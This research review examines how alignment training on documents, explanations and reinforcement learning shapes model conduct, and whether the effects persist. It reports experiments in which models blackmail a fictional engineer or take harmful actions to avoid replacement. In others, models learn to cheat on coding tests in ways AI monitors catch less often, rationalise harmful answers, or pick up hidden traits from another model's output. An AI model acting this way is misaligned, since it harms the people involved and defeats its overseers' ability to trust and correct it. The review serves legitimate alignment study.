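Language models wrote nearly all the added text in these experiments, and such text can pass on traits that it doesn't mention. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models can acquire violent tendencies, or a fondness for owls, from another model's output, even when the training data never mentions violence. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and a filter for objectionable content would not detect it.

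A toy model shows how this could happen. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its fondness for owls equals *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. A developer trains one copy to like owls, which raises *a* to 2 and so also changes the numbers it writes. A second copy then learns only from those numbers. To match them it needs *a* + *b* = 2, and ordinary training raises both parameters equally, to 1. The second copy now has half the first copy's fondness for owls. If the numbers and the fondness for owls had depended on separate parameters, the second copy would have learned only the numbers.

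The explanation requires both models to start from the same parameters. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses such an explanation, but also cites work in which a set of merely concise answers carried biases between different model families. None of the defences in that work could reliably detect those biases in the data.

This account gives no reason to expect the same effect from human writing, because human authors don't share starting parameters with a language model. Machine-written examples of good conduct, however, might carry an unwanted trait from the model that wrote them. Such a trait is unlikely to explain the main results here. Tice and colleagues used the same group of models to generate good and bad documents, so a hidden trait should have affected both sets. In the smaller version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, replacing the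 reflections with summaries removed most of the improvement in following the constitution, which would be surprising if the improvement came from hidden signals in machine-written text. Developers who add such text could check for hidden traits by training a second model on neutral documents generated by the same model and testing it for traits they didn't intend.

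## Teaching reasons, and whether the effects last

A good example often leaves the motive unclear, as with the lost wallet handed in at a shop, and a model could learn the wrong one. A developer could add scenes in which nobody is watching, or have the characters explain why they behave well. Several studies in 2026 compared examples with explanations, and some also tested whether the effects last through later reinforcement learning.

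### Practising for the test

After finding that Claude models would blackmail a fictional engineer, Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on similar situations, in which an AI system with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, such as by sabotaging a competing system. They finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses (30 million tokens) in which the AI always turned down the unethical option. They then tested the model for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

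The researchers next regenerated the responses with extra instructions, such as to work openly and within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI system still turned down the unethical option but spent more of its answer explaining why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger version with 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

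Two of the published examples show the difference. In the one from the original set, an AI system that inspects damaged boats worries at length about its goals and a careless rival, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence. In the one from the improved set, an AI system facing an unfair comparison notes that changing the performance data would falsify records, and decides to tell people that the comparison is flawed. But the extra instructions also told the model to respect rules and leave decisions to people, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations alone.

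Training this close to the test also did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways. Still, a developer who trains on the test may lose it as a warning sign without making the model much safer.

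### Somebody else's dilemma

In the most efficient training set, the "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces a dilemma rather than the AI system. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. For example, a security architect for an electricity grid says that attacks now move faster than his staff can approve a response. He wants to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number. It asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier automated response that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing instant action only where it is easy to reverse.

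Three million tokens of this advice lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of practice dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment. One possible reason is that an adviser has to explain its answer, since the architect would learn little from the word "no", while an agent can do the right thing without explaining why.

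The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude had compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewritten it. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so good questions with ordinary answers had almost no effect. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. But the rewriting could also have improved the judgement in the answers. Testing the effect of reasons alone would require two sets of answers with the same recommendations, one with the explanations removed.

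### Stories about keeping calm

The researchers also taught the constitution through documents, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss it. Training on a large set of these, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations containing the same information. The researchers suspect that a model trained on unfamiliar claims in conversation may learn that the assistant makes things up.

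Some of the stories relate more directly to human conduct, because the researchers reasoned that a model's idea of character comes largely from human psychology. These stories show AI characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and describe what the characters are thinking. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of them only described ordinary conversations with difficult users.

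The researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well, so it is unclear whether the characters' calmness helped. They could find out by writing a matching set in which the characters are just as kind but fret about every criticism. The result would be useful because an assistant that has learned to take criticism well might also take the news of its replacement well, which would make emotional maturity one of the more valuable things for it to learn from people.

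The lessons only partly carried over to the assistant's view of itself. After training, the model's answers differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

If reasons affect what a model learns from examples, then changing only the reasons should change what it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama base model, each on a different set of documents about its supposed values. One set explained that the model likes cream cheese and similar cheeses because they are affordable, and the other that it likes them because they are American. They then finetuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.

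The copies generalised differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on the same conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents.

This could have happened in two ways, however. The documents may have changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, as Li and colleagues propose, or simply made it more pro-American regardless of the cheese. Baines and colleagues separated these by comparing four versions of each model. If T is how strongly a model shows the trait, the effect of combining the two kinds of training is

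T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pro-American answers rise from 30% with neither to 35% with cheese only and 45% with documents only. If the model with both gives 50%, the formula gives zero because the two effects only add up. If it gives 65%, the extra 15 points come from the combination. Across six model families and both values, six of the twelve results were clearly above zero, one was barely above zero, and five could have been due to chance. Llama showed a strong effect from the combination for America and none for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the missing data and scoring code, but the original demonstration appears less dependable than it first looked.

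Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem. They wrote a document explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, with some help from Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and trained models on discussions of it. The test put each model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. These are the average rates of harmful actions:

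| Model | No added training | Example conversations with reasoning | Documents, then example conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents mainly made the examples more efficient. With enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

They then compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into more detailed rules. Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. A clerk told only to "protect confidential files" might shred evidence and call it protection, but that excuse is harder to believe if he knows the rule exists to protect the people named in the files.

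### Five crews and one voyage

Baines and colleagues built a harder test of what documents can do. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. It could follow a charter, or ignore the charter and choose the cheapest crew. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. The qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and further rules settle ties.

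One of the training examples is a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. Adding up each crew's fees gives these totals:

| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is both the only crew skilled enough and the cheapest, so we can't infer the dispatcher's motive from the choice of Kest. If Uvara had asked for 300 coins, a dispatcher that followed the charter would still have chosen Kest, and one that wanted profit would have chosen Uvara.

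The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers that follow the charter. After briefly training it on ordinary conversation, they finetuned it on 8,192 assignments like Kest's, where both motives give the same answer. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a control model trained on unrelated documents.

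The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. Even with a billion tokens of charter documents, it did so only 17% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%, which was still slightly more often than it followed the charter.

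In conversation, the model with the 164 examples seemed almost the same as the model without them. It recited the charter's rules when asked how it would pick a crew, and its answers favoured following rules over making money about as often as the other model's did. Questionnaire answers and behaviour also differ in the trust games, but here the model's description of itself was more flattering than its behaviour.

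### Is 2% a small amount?

The 2% figure may make this result seem more alarming than it is, because those 164 examples contain all the evidence about which motive is right. In the other 8,028, both motives predict the same choice. Suppose that, after training on the documents, the model treats a dispatcher as nine times as likely to follow the charter as to seek profit. Suppose too that a charter-follower would choose the cheaper, unqualified crew one time in 20, and a profit-seeker 19 times in 20. One such choice changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the charter to about 2 to 1 against it, and a second makes them about 40 to 1 against. A sensible learner would therefore favour the profit motive long before the 164th example.

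On this view, the documents gave the model a starting guess, and it then learned from the evidence. The control model's results support this, because 164 clear examples moved it just as easily, to 77% when they favoured the charter and to 5% when they favoured profit. But this view doesn't explain why the model kept endorsing the charter in conversation. It seems to have learned how dispatchers act in the task without revising what it says about them.

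In another experiment, the same researchers repeated the email test with Qwen2.5-32B, using the documents about fear of being shut down. This result is harder to blame on ambiguous examples, because 98% of the later examples showed good conduct. Replacing the other 2% with bad conduct still raised harmful actions from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised them to 67%, the same as in a model with no such training. The documents did help, because without them the same 2% led to harmful actions 65% of the time. A commercial training set holds millions of examples, and some of them very likely reward the wrong thing.

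### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they hope documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with finetuning examples that left out two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. One was the limit on voyages per week. This time, every example clearly favoured the charter. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

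Even that depended partly on examples inside the documents, about half of which worked through a particular assignment. In a smaller Gemma model trained on the ambiguous assignments, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules and their purpose raised it to 37%.

Training on examples can also make a model less likely to apply rules it has read about but not seen demonstrated. In another experiment, the researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, then finetuned models on programs that used four of them. GLM-4.5-Air then used those four more often, but its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. It still solved many of the problems by writing code that didn't need the undemonstrated rules.

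These results seem to contradict Anthropic's, but the two kinds of text differ. The charter's documents mostly say that a dispatcher follows the charter because that is its job, which is not much of a reason. They also concern an invented world, whereas a reason not to blackmail someone is supported by everything a model has read about threats and betrayed confidences. The stress tests therefore show that documents are a weak way to teach an arbitrary rule. They provide less evidence about whether explanations can strengthen a value that human writing already supports.

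### Rewarding good traits directly

A developer may not need documents to produce broadly good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model by rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The assistant scores well if it plainly withdraws the claim and offers only evidence the user can check.

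These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of things like deception, cheating and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

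Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment and may have the same explanation. The model has presumably learned from human text that a doctor who admits an error is likely to be honest about other things, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

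Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the improvement. Prompts that told the model to give harmful answers affected it less than the comparison model, while prompts that asked for more helpful answers worked equally well on both. After finetuning on bad medical advice, it also kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects than a comparison model did. But that comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given as much protection.

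### Rewarding the opposite

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens when training rewards a model for acting against its character. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, five rules through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. They then rewarded the model for breaking one of them.

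In one experiment, researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems and kept penalising harmful answers to plain requests. After 60 steps of training, the original model answered 82% of new disguised requests harmfully, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models with trained characters. After 120 steps, the rates were almost the same. Continuing to reward the five rules on some of the other requests slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so that rule can't explain the delay.

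The character training did change how the models reasoned. When the trained models gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The trained models had apparently retained the rules but argued their way around them. People make such excuses too, and human writing is full of them, but the experiment can't show whether the models learned them from that writing.

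In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The trained models learned to cheat despite their rule against it, and on one set of tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Part of the character survived outside the programming tasks, though. On short written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contains words like "grateful", the trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model.

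Explaining the rules made little difference. Khursheed and colleagues compared three versions of the rules. The first was a list without reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the interests of the United States. Under the third, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. All three models became about equally harmful and made similar excuses.

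This counts against the idea that any reason will protect a rule, but it is a weak test of good reasons. Few people would give America's lead in AI as their main objection to helping a credit card thief. Further training often eroded the preference for America too, which weakened the reason behind the other rules. The researchers also trained each character only once, on one small model.

### What the later training rewards

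Much of the disagreement about persistence makes sense once the studies are arranged by what came after the documents.

| Study | Later training | Effect of the earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reward for avoiding harm | Lasted, while behaviour continued to improve |
| OpenAI | Reward for correct mathematics, code and reasoning | Mostly faded, except on questions close to the documents |
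| Baines and colleagues | Examples that fitted either motive | Lasted |
| Baines and colleagues | The same, with 2% against the charter | Mostly disappeared in the task, but not in conversation |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Reward for breaking a rule | Gave way where reward opposed it, and partly survived elsewhere |

Learned conduct survives best when later reward supports it. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the versions already trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead. That is encouraging for a developer who plans to reward the same values, but the experiment did not test whether the documents' effects would last if the reward worked against them. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

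The evidence is most mixed when the reward has nothing to do with the conduct. The same kind of documents had a lasting effect in Tice and colleagues' study but little in OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI's models had also been trained on reasoning with reinforcement learning, or because most of its tests were less like the documents. The type of later training can matter even if the task stays the same. When Baines and colleagues replaced finetuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, a model that answered without reasoning first was only about 8 points more likely than a control to follow the charter. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

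When reward directly opposes the conduct, the rewarded behaviour replaces it in the situations the reward covers. Commercial training probably contains all of these cases at once, so some habits learned from a text could last while others from the same text disappear. Training is unlikely to reward an assistant for impatience with a confused pensioner, and people who rate its answers would probably mark impatience down. The habit of admitting that a program doesn't work is more likely to be lost. An engineer in a story may admit it and explain why her colleagues need to know, but if the scoring program gives points only for a passed test, the model loses reward whenever it makes the same admission. The developer would have to correct the scoring as well as add the story.

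None of these studies tested whether the effects of training on text about ordinary human conduct last through full post-training. Their documents describe AI systems, a constitution or an imaginary shipping office, so it is unknown whether a model that had read more about honest engineers would keep behaving well for longer.
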